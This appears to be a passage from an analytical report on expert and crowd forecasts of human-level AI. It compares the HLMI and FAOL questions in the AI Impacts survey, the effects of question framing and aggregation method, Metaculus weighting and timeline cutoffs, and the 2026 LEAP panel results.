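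Respondents may also have read FAOL as a question about adoption. "Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which nobody works any more, and respondents could easily have pictured that despite the instruction to think about feasibility. Their FAOL dates would then include the time it takes for employers to buy the machines, laws to change and the last human workers to retire.

The answers on single occupations make the adoption explanation less likely. Before the FAOL question, AI Impacts asks when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will become fully automatable. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that respondents in 2016 expected AI to match people at driving trucks by 2027, at retail work by 2031 and at surgery by 2053. It would have been very bold to expect haulage companies to replace all their drivers within 11 years, so respondents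 were probably thinking about what machines could do. Adoption could explain the gap only if they started thinking about it when they reached the question on all occupations, which some may have done because of the question's name. The early dates for truck drivers and surgeons are further evidence against the physical-work explanation, since both occupations involve a lot of physical skill.

The changes between rounds are a problem for both explanations. If FAOL meant HLMI plus the time needed to develop good robots or to adopt the technology, the two medians should move roughly together. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI median moved one year earlier, while the FAOL median moved 26 years later. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI median moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL median moved 48 years earlier. Under either explanation, researchers would have had to add decades to their estimates of the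 time needed for robots or adoption, then cut those estimates by decades.

Some of these movements may be due to chance. The 2016 round had only 352 respondents and the 2022 round 738, and not all of them answered the FAOL question. But Grace and colleagues tested the change in FAOL forecasts between 2022 and 2023 among respondents who had the fixed-probabilities framing, which gives a probability and asks for the year. They found that a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 200 times (p = 0.0052).

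The remaining possible explanation is the order of the questions. Before answering the FAOL question, everyone in that group thinks about four specific occupations and then about one that will be especially hard to automate. Having just thought about a hard case, they may give a later date for automating all occupations. If this explains the gap, respondents who got the FAOL question without the earlier questions should give much earlier dates.

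No such group exists in the 2023 data, since AI Impacts always asked about the occupations first. An indirect test may be possible, though, because every respondent also estimated dates for four narrower tasks, drawn at random from a list of 39. Respondents as a whole expected most of the 39 to be feasible within ten years. If examples shape what people imagine by "every task", respondents who drew hard tasks should give later dates for HLMI. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the anonymized answers are available, so anyone could check this.

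The order of the questions seems the most promising of these explanations, perhaps combined with the word "task" itself. In everyday use, a task is short and well defined, like checking an invoice or translating a letter. An occupation also includes responsibility for results and decisions about what to do next. The categories respondents named most often fit this reading well. Researchers, doctors and managers all spend much of their time working out what the problem is, which is hard to describe as a list of tasks.

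Even if question order causes the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates, the FAOL date could be at least as trustworthy. "Every task" includes the hardest one, so respondents who think only of typical tasks will put HLMI too early. But respondents who have just thought about a very difficult occupation may exaggerate how long it will take to automate. The survey cannot show which error is larger.

### One event or two

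The case for treating HLMI and FAOL as nearly the same event begins with the idea that an occupation is a large task or a collection of tasks. A person can run a school for a year well or badly, and at a certain cost, so a machine could do it better and more cheaply. If machines can do every task, they can run the school and do every other job. The definition of FAOL also treats an occupation as a task, since it requires that for any occupation "machines could be built to carry out the task".

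On this reading, FAOL cannot come after HLMI. It could come a little earlier, because some tasks, such as tidying one's own attic, are not part of anyone's occupation. The wording of FAOL is also slightly weaker, because it only requires that people be able to build the machines. The probability of FAOL by any given year should therefore be at least as high as that of HLMI. In 2023, the forecasts for 2047 were instead 50% for HLMI and, by the estimate above, about 15% for FAOL.

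Grace and colleagues note that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable. A machine could be better than a nurse at each nursing task when tested on it separately, and still be worse at a night shift that requires all of them at once. If "every task" only means every short, separate piece of work, HLMI could arrive first, and FAOL could follow once machines had learned to combine those pieces.

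This is a reasonable objection to treating the two events as identical, but it does not justify a gap of 56 years or more. Planning a shift and deciding which patient to see first are also things people do at work, and only a very narrow definition of a task would exclude them. Even under that definition, HLMI would include the separate tasks involved in AI research. Machines would be better and cheaper than people at designing experiments, writing code and analysing results, including for research into how to combine tasks into jobs. It is hard to believe that the remaining step would take another half a century. Grace and colleagues take a similar view, that HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to suggest that it is close.

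Most of the gap between HLMI and FAOL is therefore a framing effect. A few years of it may be a definitional difference, if respondents understand "task" narrowly. The definitional difference could be larger if many respondents ignored the instructions and answered about adoption, which AI Impacts did not ask about.

### How much weight the dates can bear

Neither median can be taken as AI researchers' considered forecast. The same population gave a median of 2047 for one question and 2116 for the other, and no one who had worked out a consistent view would give both dates. Individual researchers may still be consistent, because nobody had to answer both questions. Researchers who saw the questions side by side might well revise one of their answers, and it would be useful to know which. Their considered date may or may not lie between the two medians.

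The FAOL median is the less reliable of the two. Respondents with the fixed-years framing usually gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so their 2023 answers didn't cover any year after 2073. For this half of the sample, a date such as 2116 depends on the shape of the curve that AI Impacts fits to the answers. In the 2016 round, the median answers for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of FAOL were exactly 50, 100 and 200 years, which also suggests that many respondents chose convenient numbers. People who say "a hundred years" probably mean that FAOL is very far off, not that it will happen in 2116.

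The HLMI median is less erratic and is based on more answers, but researchers are far from agreeing on it. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, and 46% said a moderate amount and 10% said a lot.

The survey is more informative about the direction of change. Both medians have moved earlier in each of the last two rounds, although the questions stayed nearly the same. However respondents interpret "every task" and "every occupation", they expect both sooner than they did in 2022. The two forecasts are also closer together at the early end, so they are less contradictory about how soon researchers think very advanced AI might arrive than about the median date.

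### The date that gets quoted

Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 answers in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that people had reported the HLMI results far more widely than the FAOL results. He thinks this is partly because earlier papers gave no single headline figure, which made the results hard to summarize and let people choose the date that suited them. His analysis combines the answers to both questions into one estimate.

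Preferring HLMI is defensible because more people answered the question, and because machines that can do every task are closer to what most people mean by AGI than an economy without human jobs. But quoting only the HLMI date leaves out the best evidence of how unreliable it is. It also always makes researchers' expectations look earlier, and closer to those on Metaculus, than the full results would.

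*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the 2047 date for HLMI and, among the limitations of expert surveys, a difference of more than 69 years between HLMI and FAOL. But it describes HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a definition that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used in an older survey. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey were answering about every task. Mentioning the gap doesn't help much alongside the wrong definition, which makes the gap seem unsurprising, because automating most professions to an ordinary standard is plainly easier than automating all of them to a better one.

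## Asking for a year versus asking for a probability

AI Impacts asks its timing questions in two ways. Some respondents are given a probability and name the number of years (the fixed-probabilities framing), while others are given a number of years and name the probability (the fixed-years framing). Both framings concern the same belief, yet in 2023 the researchers who named years put HLMI half as far away as those who named probabilities. That 17-year difference is larger than the gap of 11 or 12 years between HLMI and the Strong AGI question at matched dates.

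### Two ways to read one curve

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the exact wording for the survey's narrower tasks. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents estimate how many years it will take for a task to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible, which the question describes as small, even and high chances. In the fixed-years version, they estimate how likely the task is to be feasible within the next 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI, the last period is 40 years instead of 50, a mistake in the 2016 survey that Grace and colleagues kept so that the rounds would stay comparable.

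A consistent forecaster gives the same forecast whether asked for a year or a probability. Let F(t) be the probability that HLMI arrives within t years, and suppose a researcher believes that F(20) = 50%. She answers "20 years" when the fixed-probabilities question asks how long until the probability reaches 50%, and "50%" when the fixed-years question asks for the probability within 20 years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* calls the framings logically equivalent, except that each has only three questions, and these cover different points on the curve F(t).

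A group's median answers to the two questions should match too, even if its members disagree. If the median answer to "how many years until a 50% chance?" is 20, half the group thinks HLMI is at least 50% likely within 20 years, so the median answer to "how likely is it within 20 years?" should be 50%. AI Impacts randomly assigned half of the 2023 respondents to each framing for the whole survey, so the two halves should have held similar views.

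### The 2023 answers

In the aggregate forecast, HLMI reached a 50% chance after 17 years (2040) when respondents were asked for a year, and after 34 years (2057) when they were asked for a probability. These figures come from fitted curves, but the effect is just as clear in the raw answers. The table uses the medians from Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts.

| | Fixed probabilities: years until a 50% chance | Fixed years: chance within a given time |
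|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 years |
| FAOL | 70 years | 10% within 50 years |

In the HLMI row, people asked for a year gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI. People asked for a probability gave a median of 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. The answers for a 10% chance also differ by a factor of two, with 5 years in one framing and 10 in the other.

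The FAOL row is harder to interpret because 70 years is beyond the range of the fixed-years question. With fixed probabilities, the median wait for a 10% chance of FAOL was 40 years, close to the 50 years from the fixed-years question. If the probability rises evenly from 10% after 40 years to 50% after 70, it is about 23% after 50 years (10 + 40 × 10 ÷ 30), compared with the 10% that respondents gave in the fixed-years question. So the framings disagree about FAOL too, though by less than it might appear from the table. The framing also doesn't explain why FAOL is forecast so much later than HLMI, since that gap is in both columns.

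Researchers' answers differ from one another far more than the typical answer differs between the two framings. In the fixed-years framing, the middle 70% of answers for the probability of HLMI within 20 years ranged from 4% to 75%.

The effect also appears in questions about specific jobs, not just abstract ideas like "every task". Respondents given fixed years put the chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043 at a median of 50%. Among respondents given fixed probabilities, about 85% expected the chance to reach 50% by 2043 or sooner. For 2073, the median fixed-years answer was 90%, while more than 85% of the other group expected the chance to reach 90% before 2073.

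### Earlier rounds and the latest one

Although the 2016 round's forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, its published answers allow the most direct comparison of the framings. In nine cases, the median year from the fixed-probabilities framing is also one of the years in the fixed-years question, so the two probabilities for that year can be compared.

| Event (2016 round) | Years ahead | Chance, fixed probabilities | Chance, fixed years |
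|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| Surgeon | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| Last occupation to be automated | 50 | 10% | 3.5% |
| HLMI | 40 | 50% | 30% |
| FAOL | 50 | 10% | 3% |

The fixed-years probability is lower in eight cases and equal in one. AI Impacts had seen the same tendency in most of these questions when it tested them on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, so the tendency isn't limited to AI researchers.

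The effect has appeared in every later survey that used both framings and reported them separately. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed authors from two of the same conferences in 2019 and analysed 289 forecasts of human-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. This is an easier standard than HLMI. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with its own, but the two framings can still be compared within the 2019 survey. For the 2022 round, Grace (2022) reports a wait for HLMI of 29 years among respondents who gave years and 46 years among those who gave probabilities.

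| Round | Wait, fixed probabilities | Wait, fixed years | First wait as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | – | 71% |
| 2019 | – | – | 57% |
| 2022 | 29 years | 46 years | 63% |
| 2023 | 17 years | 34 years | 50% |

The shares for 2016 and 2019 come from regressions that also control for things like where respondents studied. Both regressions use the logarithm of the waiting time, so a coefficient of −0.34 in 2016 means that people given fixed probabilities gave waits 29% shorter (e^−0.34 ≈ 0.71). The 2019 coefficient of −0.57 means 43% shorter. Zhang and colleagues write "57% shorter", apparently because they read the coefficient directly as a percentage. They also caution that none of the significant results in their regressions would survive a correction for testing many variables. The 2016 result was only just significant (p = 0.044). Neither result would be convincing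 alone, but four surveys in a row have found a difference in the same direction.

It is less clear whether the effect is growing. The share fell between 2022 and 2023, but the difference between the framings was 17 years in both rounds because both groups shortened their expected wait for HLMI by 12 years.

Press reports on the December 2024 round give only medians for the whole sample, so they don't show whether the effect has persisted. It would be surprising if the effect had vanished after four surveys.

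### Possible explanations

Zhang and colleagues leave the cause of the effect to future research, and no experiment has isolated it yet, but the published answers fit some explanations better than others.

One possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel in front of people and then asked what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Grace and colleagues mention a case closer to AI forecasting, in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower if they had first seen the odds of some rare events.

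Respondents in the fixed-years framing might therefore anchor on the years in the question. The 2019 survey offers weak evidence of this. Zhang and colleagues asked about narrower tasks at 1, 5 and 10 years, whereas the 2016 survey had used 10, 20 and 50. Forecasts for 13 of the 18 tasks common to both surveys moved earlier, even though the 2019 question was more demanding (the task had to be "achieved and made public", not just feasible). The median for human-level machine intelligence, where the years in the question hardly changed, barely moved. Among the 2016 respondents whom Zhang and colleagues contacted again, those asked with fixed probabilities gave later dates for the tasks than before. These results are consistent with shorter horizons in the question pulling forecasts closer, but AI had also improved in those three years, the definitions had changed, and few people answered both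 times.

However, anchoring on the years in the question doesn't explain forecasts of distant events well. If respondents had taken 10, 20 and 50 years as a sensible range, they should have moved their forecasts for an event like FAOL into that range. Instead, they forecast FAOL even later under the fixed-years framing.

Respondents could also anchor on their own first answer and adjust too little for later ones. Someone who starts with "5 years" for a 10% chance would then give too early a date for 50%, while someone who starts with "10%" for the next 10 years would give too low a probability for later years, which implies dates that are too late. The 2016 answers fit this quite well. For truck drivers, the framings agree at 10 years and are 15 percentage points apart at 20. For surgeons, they are 5 points apart at 10 years and 40 points apart at 50. But anchoring can't be the full explanation,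 because in 2023 the HLMI answers already differed by a factor of two at the 10% mark, where respondents had no earlier answer to that question to anchor on. AI Impacts could easily test the idea by giving some respondents the questions in reverse order.

People may also be reluctant to name distant dates. A researcher who doubts that machines will ever do every job can easily express this as a low probability, but has to write something like "500 years" or "never" if the question asks for a year. Some people do give such answers. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked only for years at fixed probabilities when forecasting when AI could do various shares of human work. They interpreted answers of more than 5,000 years as "never", and 15 of their 164 respondents gave at least one. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 15% of the fixed-probabilities group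 said that FAOL would take 500 years or more to reach a 90% chance. Few seem to have written "never". Grace and colleagues entered it as 100 million years, and the mean answer to that question was about a million, so at most about 1% of the group can have written it. Others may have had the same doubt and settled for "a hundred years". This reluctance could well affect answers about FAOL, but hardly those about retail salespeople, whom most respondents expect machines to replace within a few decades at most.

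Short horizons may also invite very low probabilities, because people who read "within 10 years" may think "surely not that soon" and write a number close to zero. For FAOL in 2023, the median was 0% within 10 years and 2% within 20. But in 2016 respondents gave a 50% chance for truck drivers within 10 years, the same as in the other framing, so they don't dismiss everything only ten years away. And for retail salespeople in 2023, answers still differed between the framings for a date 50 years ahead.

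Rounding surely plays some part, since nearly all the medians are multiples of five or ten. Most rounding should cancel out, but rounding a 3% chance down to zero always makes a forecast later. That could slightly lower the fixed-years answers for remote events, but it cannot explain a drop from 50% to 30%.

Some respondents misread the fixed-years question. In 2023, 196 participants gave probabilities that fell as the period got longer, which is inconsistent because anything that happens within 10 years has also happened within 20. A few of them seem to have treated the periods as separate and made their answers add up to 100%. Grace and colleagues removed these answers, but they would not have noticed anyone who made the same mistake with rising numbers. Those forecasts would look later than the respondents intended. This mistake was probably uncommon, because the median answers for truck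 drivers in 2016 were 50%, 75% and 95%, which add up to far more than 100%.

The most promising of these explanations seems to be that people adjust too little from their own first answer, because this would push answers to the two framings in opposite directions and applies to both near and distant events. Several of the other explanations may also contribute.

### Which framing is more accurate

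Nobody has shown which framing gives better forecasts of AI. AI Impacts doesn't claim to know, and combines the two with equal weight.

Research on other subjects gives only a little guidance. In *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (2008), Abbas, Budescu and colleagues found experimentally that asking for the probability of fixed values was slightly but consistently more accurate than asking for the values at fixed probabilities. This favours the fixed-years framing. However, an experiment can only measure accuracy for quantities whose true values soon become known, and people may handle those quite differently from a technology decades away.

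The survey's narrower tasks would be a better test, since AI had already achieved two from the 2016 list by January 2022. It beat top players at poker in 2019, about two years before the median forecast, and professional game testers at Atari games in 2020, more than 13 years early. Both results favour the fixed-probability framing because it gives earlier dates. But the 2016 respondents also expected AI to beat the best human players at *Angry Birds* by about 2020, and it had not done so when Zhang and colleagues published their paper in 2022.

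Even a long run of milestones reached early would not show which framing gives more accurate forecasts. AI researchers might just have been too pessimistic in those years, so any method that produced earlier dates would have looked better. A fair test needs to score each framing separately on many events, including some that came sooner than expected and some that came later.

### Where Metaculus fits in

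On a question about a date, Metaculus has forecasters use sliders to shape a probability curve over a timeline, instead of asking them for a year or a probability. The site shows them the resulting median and the dates by which the curve puts 25% and 75% of the probability.

Drawing a curve on a timeline resembles the fixed-probabilities framing because forecasters see dates for given probabilities. Someone who thinks "around 2035" can put the peak there and then adjust the width. The format also resembles the fixed-years framing, because the timeline is set in advance and forecasters can see how much of their curve falls before or after any year. They can leave some probability beyond the end of the timeline, so a person who doubts that AGI will ever arrive doesn't have to invent a date.

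Metaculus differs from both framings mainly in letting forecasters see the whole probability curve at once. A survey respondent who writes "20 years" for a 50% chance never sees what this implies for the next 10 years. A Metaculus forecaster can notice that the curve puts too much probability on the near future and adjust it. This should remove some of the inconsistency between the framings, but the resulting forecast could be closer to either the early dates or the late ones. Metaculus may also introduce its own anchors, such as the length of the timeline and the crowd's current forecast.

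The choice of framing affects the size of the gap between Metaculus and the survey. In 2023, the combined wait for HLMI was 24 years, with 17 years under fixed probabilities and 34 under fixed years. If the same proportions held in December 2024, that survey's combined wait of 18 years would correspond to about 13 years with fixed probabilities (18 × 17 ÷ 24) and about 26 with fixed years (18 × 34 ÷ 24), or roughly 2037 and 2050. The Strong AGI median on Metaculus was 2030 or 2031 at that time, so the like-for-like gap is 6 or 7 years if Metaculus works like the fixed-probabilities framing, and 19 or 20 if it works like the fixed-years framing. These figures are rough, and the true proportions in 2024 could be different.

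To find out which is closer, someone would have to give the same question to similar people in all three formats. AI Impacts could give a third of its respondents a version with sliders, and Metaculus could ask some forecasters for just a year or a probability before they see the curve. Until then, the combined HLMI median is a reasonable compromise for the comparison, though it could be off by several years in either direction.

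The choice of framing matters much less for FAOL. Even respondents asked for a year, who give earlier dates, had a median of 70 years in 2023, or 2093. That is about sixty years later than any recent median on the Strong AGI question.

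## Putting the answers into one form before comparing them

Dates like 2042 for HLMI and 2032 for the Strong AGI question are calculated from individual answers. AI Impacts starts from three numbers per respondent, Metaculus starts from curves that its forecasters draw, and each combines them differently. The choice of method can move a median by years even if every individual answer stays the same.

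### From three answers to one curve

Suppose a survey respondent says that HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. (These were the median answers in 2023 among people asked to give a number of years for each probability.) AI Impacts needs a full curve to estimate how likely she thinks HLMI is within 30 years, so Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to her three points.

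The gamma distribution is a common choice for waiting times because it starts at zero on the day of the survey and has a long tail of late dates. The probability density for a wait of t years is proportional to t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ), where k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it along the time axis. The survey team picks the k and θ that minimize the squared differences between the respondent's three probabilities and the curve's.

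With only two adjustable numbers, the curve can usually match two of the three points but not all three. In his reanalysis for AI Impacts, Adamczewski found that some fits give almost no weight to the 10% or the 90% point. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%. The squared difference is small, but the curve turns odds of 9 to 1 into odds of several thousand to 1, which is a very different belief. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor.

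He tried a measure of error that penalizes such mistakes more heavily, and then replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither change made much difference to the combined forecast, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable, so the choice of curve hardly affects the headline date.

The next step matters more. For each future year, AI Impacts averages the probabilities from all the individual curves.

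### How Metaculus weights its forecasters

Metaculus doesn't have to fit a curve to each forecaster's answers, since forecasters build their own curves from up to five bell-shaped components. According to Metaculus' FAQ, the site keeps only each person's latest forecast and numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest. The weight of forecast number n is proportional to e^√n.

The Metaculus FAQ describes the combined forecast in general terms as a weighted median. That fits yes-or-no questions, where each forecast is a single probability. For dates, Metaculus appears to take a weighted average of the forecasters' probability curves instead. AI Impacts also averages the curves, but weights them equally.

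With 1,900 forecasts, the weight shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) roughly every 87 places (2 × √1900), counting back from the newest. By our calculation, the newest 60 forecasts therefore have about half the total weight (1 − e^(−60/87) ≈ 0.5), and the newest 190 have about nine tenths. A date attributed to 1,900 forecasters thus mostly reflects the views of the couple of hundred who answered or updated most recently.

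Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which can make the median jump. A December 2024 copy of its Strong AGI question shows 1,437 forecasters and a median of 1 January 2032. By 22 February 2025, the question had 62 more forecasters, and the median date was 21 months earlier. If those 62 people were also the latest to answer, they had about 56% of the weight. The shift may reflect the newcomers' views rather than earlier forecasters changing their minds.

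The December reading is also better than the estimate of 2030 or 2031 for that month, which was based on forecaster counts. With the December reading, the matched gap between Strong AGI and HLMI is about ten years. A copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* from the same month has a median of 11 December 2026, 15 or 16 years before HLMI.

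Metaculus also withdraws forecasts that people haven't updated, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime. This removes old forecasts from most questions, but the Strong AGI question opened in 2020 with a closing date in 2199, so 10% of its lifetime is about 18 years. Old forecasts on the AGI questions instead lose influence because newer ones count for more.

### The average and the middle forecaster

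Suppose Carla, Dan and Eva each estimate how likely an event is to have happened by a given year. The numbers are invented.

| By | Carla | Dan | Eva | Average | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 45% | 6% | 0% | 17% | 6% |
| 2040 | 70% | 25% | 1% | 32% | 25% |
| 2050 | 80% | 50% | 2% | 44% | 50% |
| 2060 | 85% | 60% | 5% | 50% | 60% |
| 2080 | 93% | 80% | 10% | 61% | 80% |
| 2100 | 96% | 90% | 15% | 67% | 90% |

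The three people's average answer reaches 50% in 2060 and their middle answer reaches it in 2050, so the group's median year depends on which one is used.

The average is also more spread out than the middle answer. Carla pulls it above the middle answer in 2030 and 2040, and Eva pulls it below from 2050 on. Adamczewski found the same pattern in the survey for HLMI, FAOL and each of the four occupations.

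If Eva decided that the event would never happen, the average wouldn't reach 50% until about 2064 and could never rise above 67%, however sure Carla and Dan were. The median answer wouldn't change. Using the median therefore loses information if Eva knows something the others don't, but it keeps her mistake from affecting the result if she misread the question. A survey of thousands of researchers surely includes people of both kinds.

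One could combine the years instead of the probabilities. Carla reaches 50% in about 2032, Dan in 2050 and Eva after 2100, so the middle year is again 2050. Both methods give the same year because the middle probability for a given year is at least 50% if and only if most forecasters have reached 50% by then.

Averaging the years gives a meaningless result because a few enormous answers inflate the mean. In 2023, the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

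### One estimate from both questions

Adamczewski's preferred analysis differs from the published one in four ways. He combines the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, takes the median instead of the average, uses the flexible curves, and shows how much respondents disagree. The table compares his result with that of the earlier method. The third row is our estimate of what the earlier method would give if it combined both questions.

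| 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, average (our estimate) | 2037 | about 2080 | after 2110 |
| Both questions, median (Adamczewski) | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's table has 2110 for the FAOL median, where Grace and colleagues published 2116. The difference is too small to matter here.

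To get the third row, we assume that probability rises evenly between the dates in the first two rows. By 2080, HLMI is at about 66% (50 + 30 × 33 ÷ 63) and FAOL at about 35% (20 + 30 × 29 ÷ 59), for an average of 50%. In 2037, HLMI is at about 31% and Grace and colleagues put FAOL at 10%, so the average is about 20%. In 2110, the average is only 65%.

Combining the questions therefore moves the 50% date about three decades later, from 2047 to around 2080. Switching to the median then makes it only about seven years earlier. The switch has a much larger effect on the 20% date, which becomes about 11 years later, and on the 80% date, which moves earlier, to 2103.

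Adamczewski is highly confident that the flexible curves are an improvement, though their effect is minimal. He is moderately confident about combining the two questions. His confidence in using the median is "very low", even though he rates its numerical effect as high. He considers the average reasonable too, and chose the median only because it gives the same result whether applied to years or to probabilities.

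He is most confident about showing how much respondents disagreed. The middle half of respondents gave between a 1% and a 60% chance of full automation by 2048, and between 25% and 100% by 2103. The narrow band around the curve in earlier charts showed how precisely the survey had measured the average, but casual readers may have taken it for the range of expert opinion.

On FAOL, the answers for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty, so few researchers hold a view close to the average of 35% or 45%.

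The 2073 date is a fair summary for someone who regards tasks and occupations as two descriptions of one event. It is less suitable for comparison with Metaculus, which doesn't appear to use the median for dates. The published HLMI date is closer to Metaculus in method, but this may not hold for the latest round. AI Impacts planned to use Adamczewski's code for future surveys, and Portfolio's report of the 2042 date does not give the settings. If AI Impacts switched to the median in 2024, the new method could explain part of the move from 2047 to 2042.

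### Why the geometric mean of odds fails here

Some forecasting researchers prefer to combine forecasts using the geometric mean of odds. They convert each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiply the odds of all n forecasters, take the nth root and convert the result back into a probability.

The geometric mean of odds is attractive because it is more sensitive than the ordinary average to changes in small probabilities. Suppose two people give forecasts of 1% and 10%, which have an ordinary average of 5.5%. If the first person lowers their forecast to 0.1%, the average only falls to 5.05%, even though that person now thinks the event is ten times less likely. The geometric mean of odds, converted back to a probability, falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

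But a probability of 0% means odds of zero, which makes the whole product zero. In the table above, Eva's 0% for 2030 would make the combined forecast for that year 0%, whatever Carla and Dan answered. A single answer of 100% would make it 100%, and if both occur in the same year, the result is undefined. For nearly every year, Adamczewski found many curves that were practically at 0% or 100%, and many respondents had entered those numbers themselves.

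He could avoid the problem by replacing extreme answers with milder ones, for instance by treating everything below 1% as 1%, but the result then depends heavily on where he sets the limit. He found that the ordinary average gives roughly the same curve as the geometric mean with limits at about 10% and 90%. This is a weakness of the ordinary average, because the published forecasts then barely reflect the difference between "unlikely" and "almost impossible". It would be odd to distrust answers beyond 10% and 90% when half the respondents had been asked for exactly those points.

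### Where the timeline ends

The Strong AGI question's timeline once ran to December 2199, but later copies of the page show it ending around 2080. The effect on the median depends on how Metaculus treats dates after the timeline ends.

According to Metaculus' FAQ, forecasters have to fit all their probability inside the range if a question's upper bound is closed, but can put some of it beyond the end if the bound is open. A question with an open upper bound can also resolve as later than the last date shown. The older copies of the Strong AGI question have an open upper bound, and 2.7% of the probability was after 2199 as of December 2024. This 2.7% counts towards the total, so it affects the median in the same way as probability on any other late date.

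Shortening the timeline therefore shouldn't move the median, as long as the bound stays open and forecasters put the rest of their probability beyond it, but cutting off the tail would. In the December 2024 copy, Metaculus shows 25% of the probability before 26 July 2027 and 50% before 1 January 2032, so each percentage point near the median spans about 2.1 months (53 months ÷ 25 points). Without the 2.7% after 2199, the new median would be where the old curve reaches 48.65% (97.3 ÷ 2), which is 1.35 points, or about three months, earlier.

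Cutting the forecast off at 2080 removes more probability. The same copy puts 25% on dates more than 18 years away and 2.7% on dates more than 175 years away, so the percentage left beyond a given date is roughly 460 divided by the number of years until that date. For 2080, which was 55 years away, this gives about 8%. Removing that 8% would move the median to the point where the old curve reaches about 46%, which is around April 2031, between eight and nine months earlier.

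The Strong AGI median moved eight months earlier between October 2025 and July 2026, but Metaculus apparently shortened the timeline in between. The same calculation, applied to the curve in the October copy on Metaculus, gives a shift of about ten months if the tail was lost, which is enough to explain the whole move. The bound is probably still open, since AGI could arrive after 2080. Until someone confirms that it is open, though, the move is weak evidence that forecasters became more optimistic about AI.

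If AI Impacts had made the same cut in its 2023 survey, dropping all probability after 2080, about 66% of the HLMI curve and 35% of the FAOL curve would remain. The new medians would be about 2038 and 2047, where the original curves reach 33% and 17%. The gap between HLMI and FAOL would shrink from more than sixty years to nine without anyone changing an answer. Forecasts that assume AGI will arrive by some date have the same effect, because they also leave out the people who expect it much later or never.

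### A checklist for comparing two dates

1. Read both definitions and note where the events differ. None of the later steps can correct for this.
2. Use forecasts from the same month. If the answers are in "years from now", count from the day people answered, not from the day of publication.
3. Make sure that both dates are the point where a combined curve reaches 50%. The peak of a curve, or the average of the years people named, is something else.
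4. Combine the answers in the same way for both groups, if the individual forecasts are available. Otherwise, choose the published figures whose methods are most alike, and check whether recent answers count for more.
5. Find out whether people named years or probabilities. If one group did something different, give a range for the gap instead of a single number.
6. Check what happened to very late dates and to "never". If one forecast leaves them out, restore the missing probability or cut the other forecast at the same year.
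7. Compare an early and a late point on each curve, such as 25% and 75%, as well as the medians.

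## Comparing different forecasters on the same or similar wording

Two forecasts in the same form can still differ because the questions differ or because the forecasters do. Separating these causes requires asking different forecasters the same question. If the format and date also match, any remaining gap is disagreement between the forecasters.

Nobody has asked the Metaculus crowd and the AI Impacts researchers the same question with the same wording. Several surveys have made similar comparisons, but with other groups or slightly different wording. In some of them the groups' forecasts are decades apart, but non-experts sometimes predict earlier dates than experts and sometimes later ones.

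### Experts and superforecasters in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists about the future of AI. LEAP also includes superforecasters, people who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives both groups' answers, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026, to a question about AGI.

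LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labour.

LEAP's definition is much harder to meet than the tests in the Strong AGI question, which a system could pass without being able to do anyone's job. It is easier to meet than HLMI in most ways, because HLMI includes physical work, allows no exceptions and requires machines to be cheaper than people. LEAP's 90th-percentile standard could make its definition stricter in one respect, since the HLMI definition doesn't specify how good the human workers are.

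Panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year in which they expect this if it happens. The median probability was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. This three-year difference between the groups is small compared with the experts' own uncertainty, since they gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

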